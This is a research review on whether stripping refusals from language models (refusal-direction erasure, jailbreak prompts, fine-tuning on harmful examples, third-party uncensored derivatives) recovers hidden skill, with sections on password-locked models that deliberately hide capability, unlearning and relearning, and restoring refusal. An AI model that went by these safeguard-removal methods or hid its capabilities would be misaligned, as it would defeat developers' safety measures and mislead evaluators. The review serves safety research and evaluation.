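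Short-answer tests miss this kind of damage. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) describes the same sort of erasure in six models with 8 to 32 billion weights, tested on 1,000 general knowledge questions that they had to answer without reasoning first. Five models' scores changed by less than a percentage point. Qwen3 32B's score fell from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent, while erasing a random direction left it at 74.8.

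The larger losses on reasoning have two possible explanations, and only the second supports the coupling account. A long chain of thought has many steps, so slight disturbances to each can add up to a wrong answer, even if the erased direction has no role in reasoning. Alternatively, the refusal direction may contribute to reasoning, in which case the shared-parts claim is true of these models. But erasing the direction would then lower a model's score even if refusal training had never harmed its reasoning.

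The effect on truthfulness is more consistent. Halloran found that erasure raised the error rate on TruthfulQA in all six models, by 3.6 points on average, and Arditi and colleagues had seen losses in all 13 of theirs, averaging 3.2 points. But the erased models did not become unreliable in general. When Halloran had them summarise records of council meetings, the share of summaries with a factual inconsistency fell by 1.7 points on average. This fits Arditi and colleagues' explanation that refusal training makes models readier to object, which also helps them on TruthfulQA. Further training, by contrast, raised the share of inconsistent summaries by 41.2 points.

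Halloran then trained the erased models further on a large collection of harmless instructions. Refusals came back in every model. The three chat models regained between 40.5 and 69.8 per cent of theirs, and the Qwen2.5 reasoning model refused more than it had originally. The models also became much worse at writing prompts that make other models misbehave, while their general ability and accuracy held up. Because refusals returned at the same time, the models may have become less willing to write such prompts, less able to, or both. Help with cyberattacks improved in half of the models and declined in the other half, which doesn't look like a general loss of skill.

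### When there was little skill to release

Removing refusal can release only skill that a model already has. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) asked how much removal helps with legitimate security work, such as repairing vulnerable code and analysing patches. Their main experiment used three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, all very small by current standards. They tested the models on 60 prompts, of which 30 covered defensive security, 20 covered general skills and 10 were requests for misuse. They scored security answers from 0 to 1.

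| Condition | Security score | Security refusals | General score | Misuse requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction erased | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction erased | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Trained on harmless general examples | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

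Erasing the refusal direction in the activations raised the security score by only 0.04, no more than training on harmless general examples did. Training on security tasks raised it to 0.87. The refusal rates suggest that erasure had little effect because the models were mostly not refusing in the first place. A supporter of gating might instead say that the erasure failed, and a supporter of coupling might say that the skill was gone.

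The unmodified models refused 17 per cent of the security prompts. If they had answered those as well as the rest, their score would have risen from 0.46 to 0.46 / 0.83, or about 0.55. Even perfect answers to the refused prompts would have raised it only to 0.46 + 0.17 = 0.63, if their other answers stayed the same. The gap between 0.63 and 0.87 must therefore come from something that training added.

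Refusal could have been more common than 17 per cent, because Isaac and Gervais detected it by looking for explicit refusal phrases. Hedged or deliberately vague answers would have counted as attempts. But a small supplementary test suggests that the failures came from lack of skill. They gave the 1.5-billion-weight model four pieces of code to repair and ran the repaired code. The model refused none of the tasks and repaired one piece. It still repaired one with the refusal direction erased, and two after training on security tasks.

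Training may not have added deep security skill either. The score is the share of required concepts that an answer mentions, and the 240 training examples covered the same kinds of task as the test, so a model could score higher by learning which terms a good answer contains. The repair test measures something more substantial, but the whole improvement on it amounts to one piece of code.

The sample is also too small for the change from 0.46 to 0.50 to mean much. In a pilot with 26 prompts, erasing the refusal direction lowered the largest model's score from 0.61 to 0.53, but in the full test it raised that model's score from 0.39 to 0.54. Erasure had its clearest effect on the misuse requests, where the share answered rose from 0.10 to 0.47 (from about 3 in 30 to about 14). Erasing a random direction did not change that share. So the erasure did weaken refusal where the models had been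 refusing, and we can learn little about either account from the security tasks.

### Knowledge multiplied by compliance

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put willingness and competence into one number for larger models. They wanted to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability, a model's ability to give accurate and usable help with a harmful request. Nobody has a public test made of real weapons questions with expert answers, and publishing one would be risky. So they measured two things separately and multiplied them:

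*effective dangerous capability = knowledge × compliance*

Knowledge is a model's accuracy on WMDP. Compliance is the share of 1,111 harmful requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the model goes along with, as judged by a second model. The safety gap is the difference in the product of knowledge and compliance before and after refusal is removed.

They measure knowledge by checking which of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, rather than asking it to write an answer. This works even if the model's most likely reply would be a refusal, so they can test the safety-trained model's recall of facts without removing anything from it.

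The biology results for two Llama models are typical. The last column shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the quality of the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

| Model | Knowledge | Compliance | Product | Trivia quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unmodified | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal direction erased | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on harmful examples | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
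| Llama 3.1 405B, unmodified | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, trained on harmful examples | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Across nine models and three subjects, erasing the refusal direction never changed a knowledge score by more than two points. Larger models know more, so the safety gap grows with size. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the developers' safety measures mainly reduce compliance and don't remove knowledge. However, they compare the safety-trained model with the same model after refusal is removed, so like the earlier erasure results, theirs can't detect anything that safety training had already removed.

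The product also doesn't capture damage to the model's written answers. Training Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples left its knowledge score at 0.73, but its trivia quality fell from 0.93 to 0.70, a loss of a quarter. The knowledge test only asks a model to choose among four letters, so a model can pass it while its written answers get worse. If the answers to harmful requests worsened by the same proportion, the 0.53 in the table should be about 0.40. The loss in trivia quality was smaller in the largest model, and erasure caused almost none.

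Guessing also inflates the product. A model that knew nothing would get a quarter of the WMDP questions right, so if it complied with every request, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, unmodified, scored 0.37 on chemistry and complied with 78 per cent of the chemistry requests, for a product of 0.29. Corrected for guessing, its chemistry score is (0.37 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.16 and the product is about 0.12.

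Training can change how often a model complies even when it isn't intended to remove refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples of safe answers, many of which were refusals, and its compliance with the biology requests rose from zero to 86 per cent. Halloran's harmless training lowered compliance in models whose refusal direction he had already erased. The two studies used different data, so the cause isn't clear, but neither result required a change in what the models knew.

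The knowledge score is measured on questions that models rarely refuse, and the compliance score on requests that they usually refuse. Multiplying the two relies on the measure's most important assumption, that a model is as skilled at the refused requests as at the permitted questions, which is what the gating account claims. Suppose refusal training had halved Llama 3.1 8B's ability to plan a laboratory procedure for a weapon but left its recall of biology intact. With its refusal direction erased, the model would still score 0.74 for knowledge and 0.98 for compliance, so the product would still be 0.73. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger if models are less capable of answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

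## Removing refusal from models that act as agents

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, the program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished or uses up its budget. In Dombrowski and colleagues' knowledge test, a model only has to choose one of four letters. An agent has to plan, call tools in a workable order and notice errors, so any damage to its skills has many more chances to show.

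Small losses in accuracy also compound over the steps of a task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model can't repair its mistakes. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes 0.99^20 of its tasks, or 82 per cent. If removing refusal lowers the rate per step to 97 per cent, it finishes only 54 per cent. Real agents can often recover from errors, but removing refusal may damage that ability too.

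Zhu and colleagues saw a loss of this kind in an agent doing open-ended biology research. Prompts designed to get past safeguards lowered its score by 40 per cent on average, compared with 8 to 15 per cent on single questions. The agent was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6, so refusal can explain little of the result. Zhu and colleagues call the finding preliminary because the agent only partly followed some of the prompts, and because prompts written for single questions can be adapted to a multi-step task in many ways.

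Willingness is also harder to measure in agents. An agent that refuses at the fourth of six steps has failed the task, whereas a chatbot that apologises after answering has still given the answer.

### Harmful tasks and their harmless twins

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether agents keep their skill once they stop refusing. It contains 110 malicious tasks, on subjects from fraud to harassment, that each require two to eight tools. The tools are imitations that return prepared results. Every task has a harmless twin on the same topic. For example, one harmful task involves ordering a forged passport, and its twin involves reporting a lost passport to a consulate. A checklist gives credit for calling the right tools in the right order with the right details.

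They ran 15 models on the tasks with and without a fixed prompt designed to get past refusals. The scores below count only the runs in which the model didn't refuse, and the last column is the harmful score divided by the harmless one.

| Model | Refused without the prompt | Refused with it | Harmful score with it | Harmless score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 16.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 1.00 |
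| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 13.6% | 84.2% | 89.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 2.3% | 69.8% | 79.9% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.4% | 3.5% | 58.1% | 64.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 41.7% | 77.1% | 66.8% | 1.15 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that the models keep their basic skills as agents. The result fits the gating account, but the ratio of the two scores doesn't measure how much of its original skill a model recovers. Both scores come from the same safety-trained model, so a general loss of skill would lower both without changing the ratio.

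The comparison also assumes that the twins are equally hard. Claude 3 Opus did better on the harmful tasks, and a prompt for getting past refusals is unlikely to have made it more skilled. Perhaps the harmful versions were easier, or perhaps the tasks it still refused were the hard ones. Scores that leave out refused runs can also be erratic when few runs remain. Without the special prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.0 per cent on the harmful tasks it attempted, but only 37.4 per cent by the same measure on a second, private set of tasks.

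Some runs counted as attempts were partial refusals. GPT-4o sometimes went along with a task that called for a post encouraging self-harm, but then wrote one discouraging it. Such runs score poorly on the checklist, so unwillingness lowers the measured competence.

The most important assumption for the coupling account is that a harmful task needs the same skills as its harmless twin. This is mostly true in AgentHarm, where both involve searching, reading pages and sending messages with simple tools. The benchmark could therefore detect a prompt that badly damaged tool use in general, but it could hardly detect the loss that the targeted-skill claim predicts, which is confined to the specialised parts of dangerous work.

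### Security agents with their refusals reduced

David and Gervais tested more specialised work, using 30 small defensive security tasks in which the agent is authorised to investigate planted bugs in an isolated environment. Depending on the task, it must find a flaw, check whether the flawed code is reachable, show that the flaw can be triggered, confirm that a patch works, or write a report for whoever has to fix the flaw. A program decides whether each run succeeded, so a well-written report that names the wrong function fails.

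They compared four stock models, as released by their developers, with derivatives that third parties had altered to refuse less. Every model attempted every task five times. With two extra prompts for the largest model, this made 1,500 security runs. They also did 800 control runs on ordinary coding tasks. The table gives success rates for the stock model and then its derivative, pooling the two sets of coding tasks. The evidence score, from 0 to 5, counts things like reading the right file and naming the right function.

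| Model pair | Security success | Coding success | Security evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 0% → 39% | 3.27 → 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% → 10.7% | 0% → 41% | 1.64 → 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 1% → 1% | 3.17 → 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% → 0.0% | 1% → 0% | 2.80 → 0.21 |

The stock 31B Gemma model didn't refuse in any of its 150 security runs, and David and Gervais found none in which it quietly skipped a step to avoid doing something objectionable. By their measure, its willingness, *w*, was 1, and so was the derivative's. If only willingness had changed, the two should have scored the same, but the stock model succeeded once and the derivative 21 times. This doesn't fit the simplest gating account, in which Gemma had the skill all along and its refusals were hiding it. The gap is unlikely to be chance, though the evidence is weaker than 150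 runs suggest because five attempts at one task aren't independent. A test that treated the 30 tasks as the units gave a probability of about 0.02 for a gap this large arising by chance.

A supporter of gating could answer that a model may hold back without refusing, and this does happen. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that putting examples of refusals in the input lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on two tests of legitimate tool use by 8 and 20 points, with no change to its weights. But when David and Gervais told the stock 31B model that the work was authorised and defensive, it succeeded in none of 150 runs. The gap was also wider on the coding controls, which include tasks no model has a reason to avoid, such as fixing a mistaken branch condition.

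So the derivative was a better agent overall, at least in this set-up. Across all runs, it named the expected piece of code 81 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the stock model. In one run, the stock model read the right file but blamed the function `read_user_file` when the flaw was in `open_user_file`, which the derivative named correctly. These results fit the coupling account, on which refusal training reduced Gemma's general skill and removing the refusals restored it.

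A third party made the derivative from the finished Gemma model, so it isn't the same as Gemma before refusal training. David and Gervais warn that editing the weights, compressing them, changing the template that formats the conversation, or training the model further could each have altered more than refusal. Further training might have added skill, while an edit that only erases refusal would help only if the refusal mechanism interfered with the model's work as it ran. The other two model families didn't gain at all, though Qwen's fall from eight successes to three is small enough to be noise.

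The usual correction for removal damage doesn't help here either, because both stock Gemma models scored zero on the permitted coding tasks.

No model solved any of the tasks that involved triggering a flaw or verifying a patch, so the security tasks closest to what refusal training discourages gave no information. Like the small models tested in *Ablating Safety*, these models had little or no skill at such tasks to release. All 21 of the 31B derivative's successes came from the other 90 runs, so it succeeded in 23 per cent of runs on the kinds of task it could do at all.

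### When the tool call fails

An agent can have the skill a task requires and still score zero because it formats its tool calls incorrectly. David and Gervais's Llama derivative failed mainly in this way. They classified 124 of its 150 security runs as tool failures, compared with 35 for the stock model.

This changes what its score of zero means. Of the stock model's 115 runs without a tool failure, five succeeded, or 4.3 per cent. At that rate, the derivative's 26 remaining runs should have produced about one success, so zero successes are compatible with no loss of security skill whatever. Adding a factor *t* for the share of attempts in which the tools work makes this visible:

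*score = w × t × c*

Here *c* is the success rate when the agent is willing and its tools work. The derivative's *t* fell from 0.77 to 0.17, and we can't determine from the experiment what happened to its *c*. The fall in *t* is probably damage from removing refusal, which tests that ask for a single answer could easily miss. When Halloran erased the refusal direction from the same Llama model, its scores didn't fall on any of his seven general tests. The derivative may have been altered differently, so its fall in *t* doesn't show that erasing the direction ruins tool use.

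Tool failures can also make a stock model look worse than it is. At first, David and Gervais's program accepted actions in only one exact format. On a subset of ten tasks, the stock 31B Gemma failed all 50 runs through tool errors, while its derivative had one such failure. They then used a more forgiving program, which listed the files at the start and repaired some common mistakes. The stock model's tool failures disappeared and its evidence score rose from 0.20 to 3.36, with the same weights. It still succeeded in none of the 50 runs, while the derivative's successes rose from 5 to 10. The strict format explains why the stock model first seemed barely able to read a file, but not why it succeeded less often than the derivative.

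Other studies also suggest that agents can score poorly because they mishandle tool calls rather than because they lack skill. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scored 38.6 per cent and the 8-billion-weight version 42.7, an odd ranking if the scores measured skill. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Llama models often struggled to write valid tool calls in their format. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and traced the poor results of the two weakest to malformed tool calls and stopping too early, which they distinguish from a lack of security knowledge. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some open models stop calling tools when they must also answer in a fixed format, although they can do either alone. A change outside the weights restored the tool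 calls. Evaluators who compare agents before and after removing refusal therefore have to count tool failures separately, or they may mistake formatting errors for lost skill.

### One agent, trained with and without refusals

The cleanest way to avoid the uncertainty about derivatives is to train both versions of an agent. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Task Completion*, training versions of Qwen3.5-9B to operate a desktop computer from recordings of successful tasks. Some versions also learned from recordings in which the right response was to refuse, and every version had the same number of training steps. The table shows the share of ordinary computer tasks each version completed and the share of risky situations in which it avoided causing harm.

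| Training recordings | Ordinary tasks completed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Successful tasks and 81 refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Successful tasks and more refusals | 43.21% | 66.70% |

Training on 81 refusals greatly changed the agent's behavior and lowered its score on ordinary tasks by about half a point, which is close to what the gating account predicts. Training on the larger set of refusals lowered the score by nearly six points and made the agent no safer than the smaller set did. The agent may have become less willing to do ordinary tasks and started refusing them, or it may have become worse at them. Kang and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the extra refusals may also have replaced useful practice.

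Whether refusal training harms competence seems to depend a good deal on how much of it there is and what it is mixed with, as the third row suggests. When Kang and colleagues trained the model on the 81 refusals together with recordings of an agent that avoided a hazard and still finished its task, the model completed 49.72 per cent of the ordinary tasks and avoided harm in 66.30 per cent of the risky situations.

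The starting model had probably already been through some refusal training, so the first row isn't a pure baseline. The measure of avoided harm also includes runs in which the agent failed rather than refused, and nobody tested how well either version could carry out the tasks it had learned to refuse.

### Stronger agents

No one seems to have published a comparison of a leading late-2026 agent with and without its refusals. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models above are much weaker than the best agents, and only the developer of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra can alter its weights. Some developers already have helpful-only versions. Zhu and colleagues ran a helpful-only model as an agent, but they compared it only with itself under different prompts.

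Jones and colleagues compared skill and refusal without removing refusal from their models. They asked the models to attack 20 deliberately vulnerable web pages at an address on the tester's own machine, then presented the same pages under the address of a real website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused every task at the real-looking address but were among the models that did very well at the local one. They clearly still had the skill for these basic web attacks. Without a baseline model, though, we can't tell whether refusal training had reduced that skill.

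In some settings, strong agents have no refusals to remove. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that refusals learned in conversation don't reliably carry over to tool calls. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) recorded no refusals from agents controlling robots, including GPT-6 Astra, even when the instruction was openly harmful. Astra reached an unsafe outcome in 72 per cent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 94 per cent at its highest. Since it never refused, greater willingness to comply can't explain the increase, and the paper concludes that Astra became better at completing the tasks.

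## Restoring skill and restoring refusal

When a model whose refusal has been removed scores below its baseline, the missing skill may be hidden or gone. Retraining can help show which, because a hidden skill should return much faster than a lost one. Refusal can also be lost, for instance when a company trains a chat model further on legal or medical text, and researchers have tried to restore it. Skill usually returns quickly, and refusal also returns, but making the model refuse only the right requests takes more care.

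### Skills under a wrapper

Jain and colleagues built several small models so that they would know what skill each contained. One was the counting model that learned to count *b* by counting *a* and adding a constant. They made some of the models with a program that translates a written algorithm directly into a network's weights, and trained others to count and locate letters in strings from an artificial grammar.

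They trained models of the second type to count only *b*, on strings in which *b* often occurred exactly once more than *a*. The models that had rarely counted *b* before soon miscounted *a*. But a simple classifier could usually still read the number of *a*s from their internal activations. When training had changed the weights only gently, deleting the wrapper, a set of 5 to 15 neurons, restored most of the old skill.

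Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count *a* again. Models that had often counted *b* in pretraining were counting *a* well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had hardly ever counted *b* took about 3,000. A model that had only learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps to master *a*, and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment). So in the slowest case the old skill saved only a third of the training. With the larger learning rate and no fixed relation between the two letters, training changed which letters the compiled models attended to, rather than only adding a wrapper.

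A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues taught them to include a plot twist on request, trained them not to, and then trained them to do it again. At the start of this last stage, two of the six versions included twists in 12 per cent of their stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. The table shows how the share grew.

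| Retraining steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained out, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that could once write twists regained the skill faster than the control learned it, but the control caught up by 3,000 steps. A test run only at the end would not have distinguished a hidden skill from a new one.

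These toy tasks differ from refusal in two ways. Jain and colleagues say a model has a skill if a simple readout from some layer gives the right answer. That test works for the number of *a*s in a string, but no single layer is likely to contain a finished plan for a cyberattack. Training in the counting experiment also favored keeping the old skill, because counting *a* was the easiest way to get *b* right. Refusal training doesn't reward a model for working out a harmful answer before declining. The story models are a closer match to refusal, since nothing in their training required them to keep the ability to write a twist, and it still came back early.

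### Skills behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately hid skills in seven-billion-parameter models. They trained each model to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a DeepSeek coding model wrote good programs with the password, but without it wrote programs like those of a one-billion-parameter model. They then tried to recover the skill through further training without the password.

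In this design, the score with the password shows how good the hidden skill is, so the researchers could tell whether they had recovered all of it. There is no such score for safety-trained models.

On programming and competition mathematics, one worked solution from GPT-4 was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the correct letter teaches a model less than a full solution does. When asked to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, the models improved but never reached their scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't imitate the reference explanations well, and that the hidden skill came from reinforcement learning, which works better on this task than training on those explanations.

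The quality of the examples also mattered. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their full hidden ability. A model that learned to stop refusing by training on mediocre answers could fall short in the same way, even if refusal training had not damaged its skill.

Training on one area of mathematics also restored skill in the others, and in a model locked on both programming and mathematics, examples from one subject unlocked the other. This mostly held even when each area had its own password. The gating account predicts that recovery will spread in the same way when refusal hides the skill.

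Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing the model any. That recovered most of the skill in programming, where the locked model was sometimes right and training could reinforce its correct answers. It worked badly in mathematics, where the locked model almost never got an answer right. A model that refuses every request would produce no correct answers to reward.

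Very small models, with 18 million weights, could still be unlocked when they were trained with the lock from the start, but they needed two to four times as many examples. This experiment tested the objection that the earlier lock was bound to come off easily because it was a thin layer added to a finished model.

A more serious objection is that the locking preserved the skill. Half of the locking examples contained the password and rewarded the model for doing its best work, so the model kept practising the skill it was learning to hide. Developers include no such practice for the tasks they train a model to refuse. The experiment therefore shows how a gate behaves when someone retrains the model, but not whether refusal training builds one. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly note that when a few examples undid safety training in earlier studies, it was unclear whether the examples revealed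 a hidden skill or taught it again.

### Facts that training tried to erase

The objection is weaker when training works directly against what a model knows, as unlearning methods do. These methods try to make a trained model forget chosen material while keeping everything else.

Deeb and Roger give an exact meaning to "forget". The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method had really removed that fact, the resulting weights would tell us nothing about whether the year was 1948 or 1949. Formally, if *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* the weights before unlearning and *U(θ)* the weights after it, the condition is

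*I(U(θ); Y) = 0*

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real network, so they use the relearning test instead, retraining the model on most of the facts and checking whether the rest come back.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One lowers the probability the model gives to the facts, one disrupts its activations on the chosen subject, and one teaches it wrong answers. The facts included the years of historical events and a set of questions from the WMDP test, with overlapping questions removed. After retraining on 628 questions, the models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. In one series of tests, the unlearning was so strong that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent, and retraining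 still recovered the unlearned facts.

The result was different for facts that the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught these to the model by further training, and then tried to make it forget them. With two of the three methods, the model recovered less than 35 per cent after retraining. Some of that recovery was guessing, since a model that had never seen the birth years scored 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of the birth years, a model that had completely forgotten them would also show a recovery of about a third.

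Deeb and Roger take this as a warning against testing unlearning methods on recently taught facts. It may also matter for refusal training, because developers now add much of a model's programming and agent skill at the same stage, post-training. If late-learned material is easier to erase, refusal training could damage those skills while leaving older knowledge intact. But the evidence comes from one set of invented birth years, and skills may not behave like facts.

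If untrained facts return in the relearning test, they must have been in the weights. Their failure to return doesn't show that they are gone, because the model may have hidden each fact in a different place, so that uncovering some did nothing for the others. Deeb and Roger built a difficult case in which a model had to hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden years from 35 to 83 per cent. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, though they don't claim that it would catch every kind, or that it works for skills such as programming, which the dispute over refusal is mostly about.

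Later work mostly agrees with them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes retraining 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on the forgotten biology and cybersecurity questions rose by 27 points for the method that disrupts activations and 30 points for a variant. Some other versions barely recovered, but only because unlearning had badly damaged the whole model. Poor recovery is therefore evidence of lost skill only if the model otherwise works normally.

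*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an even faster return. After four edits meant to suppress a memorised secret, a model reproduced it within one to three training steps, compared with two for the unedited model. This training used the secret itself, so the speed alone doesn't show that the secret had survived. A classifier could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model's activations, which is better evidence that it had.

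The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that one common unlearning method leaves the weights at a point where a small change reverses the forgetting. A newer version prepares the model for such changes during unlearning and reportedly resists reversal much better.

### What absence looks like

To recognise hidden knowledge in a model, researchers need to know how a model that never learned it behaves. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. Their strictest filter removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, including a good deal of harmless biology.

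The filtered models knew much less about the target subject but did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this retraining throughout the tests, which ran for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say that earlier attempts to make finished models resist retraining consistently fail within several hundred steps or fewer.

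Somebody with enough text and computing power could presumably still teach a filtered model the subject, since the 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 per cent of each model's pretraining data. But the model would have to learn the subject, which would take something closer to the original amount of training, whereas a password-locked model needed only a few examples.

The baseline was also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right. Retraining therefore had only a modest amount of knowledge to restore, and the experiment doesn't show how a much stronger model would respond.

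The filtered models lacked dangerous facts about biology, but they could still reason about the subject and use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Removing specific knowledge might therefore do little to limit an agent that can search the web. None of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

*DETER* (2026) extends filtering in models with up to one billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The method leaves documents out of the training data and also pushes the model away from some of them during pretraining.

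Password-locked skills and filtered knowledge are the two extremes in how easily they can be restored, and a skill that refusal training had partly damaged should fall somewhere between them. None of these experiments measured such a skill. They tested locked skills, unlearned facts and letter counts, and in each case the researchers chose how to suppress the material.

### Putting refusal back

If refusal were a simple switch, turning it on should be as easy as turning it off. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), using pairs of prompts that contained the same two-option question. One prompt asked for the answer, and the other told the model to withhold it and refuse.

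When they copied the activations at the last token from the answering run into the refusing run, the model gave the right answer every time. When they copied them in the opposite direction, at one layer, the model still answered half of the questions and refused none. It stopped answering only after they copied the activations at the last three tokens, and it then refused 84 per cent of the time.

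When Liu and colleagues told the model to give the wrong option instead of telling it to refuse, copying at a single token worked equally well in both directions. So not every instruction that overrides an answer produces this asymmetry.

They also calculated the average difference between the refusing and answering activations, and added multiples of it to the answering runs. Adding half of this difference cut correct answers from 100 per cent to zero, but refusals reached 84 per cent only when they added twice the difference. Smaller multiples also produced replies that mixed an answer with a refusal or contained neither.

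In larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, adding or removing the average difference had hardly any effect, although copying whole activations still showed the same asymmetry. In a Gemma 4 model, removing it could bring answers back, but adding it didn't produce proper refusals. The experiment also differs from ordinary safety training, because the refusals came from an instruction in the prompt. A smaller test with realistic harmful requests gave a similar pattern, which Liu and colleagues call weaker and more mixed. In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, where refusal did come from training, adding the refusal direction made 13 chat models refuse harmless requests.

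Making a model refuse everything isn't much of a repair, though. A useful method has to restore refusal for harmful requests and leave the rest alone. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tried to do this for five models that other people had made by training Llama 2 or Gemma 2 chat models further on medical, legal or financial text. They took the refusal direction *r* from the original chat model and edited the weights of the specialised one, so that a layer's output *h* becomes

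*h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r*

Here *Π* keeps only the part of the output that lies along directions typical of harmful requests, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. The output for a harmless request should have little in that part, so the edit should barely change it.

The table shows the share of harmful requests in each model's specialism that the model complied with, and how many percentage points the edit added to its refusal rate on 1,000 harmless instructions. The last column shows the increase in that rate from adding a refusal direction to the activations instead.

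| Model | Harmful requests answered | Added false refusals, edit | Added false refusals, plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.78% → 11.56% | 0.2 | 98.5 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 | 97.9 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.45% → 7.05% | 0.1 | 93.4 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% → 5.44% | 0.3 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.83% → 7.04% | 1.3 | 91.2 |

Plain addition makes the models refuse nearly everything. The edit is far more selective, but its benefit is uneven, and Chhabra and colleagues had to tune its settings for each model. Four of the five models still refused at least 99 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests before the edit, so the edit mainly strengthened refusals that gave way under pressure or within the model's specialism.

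Chhabra and colleagues also found that the medical Llama model's refusal signal, at the layer they edited, was about a quarter weaker than in the original model. Almost all of the drop came from weaker input from earlier layers, not from changes to that layer's own weights. The medical training had left much of the refusal mechanism in place, as later training had left the counting skill in place in Jain and colleagues' models. Halloran's finding that harmless training brought back some refusals after erasure may have a similar explanation.

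### A gate that closes badly

To refuse, a model may have to recognise the request as harmful, stop the answer it would otherwise give, and write a coherent refusal. If so, disrupting any one of these steps can let the answer through, but supplying one step won't produce a refusal if another is missing.

If so, the results of Liu and colleagues count against the idea that refusal is one switch in one place, but the gating account doesn't need that idea. Its independence claim is only that the skill behind the refusal is unchanged. A gate that opens easily and closes badly would still fit that claim, although a developer could rely on it much less. The experiment can't test the independence claim, because the refusals came from the prompt and the weights were the same in both runs.

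It does show how a gate could be mistaken for a loss of skill. At half strength, the push left Qwen2.5 7B with no correct answers, and many of its replies may not have been refusals. An evaluator who counted every reply without a refusal phrase as an attempt would then record high willingness and zero competence, even though the model could still answer every question once the push was removed.

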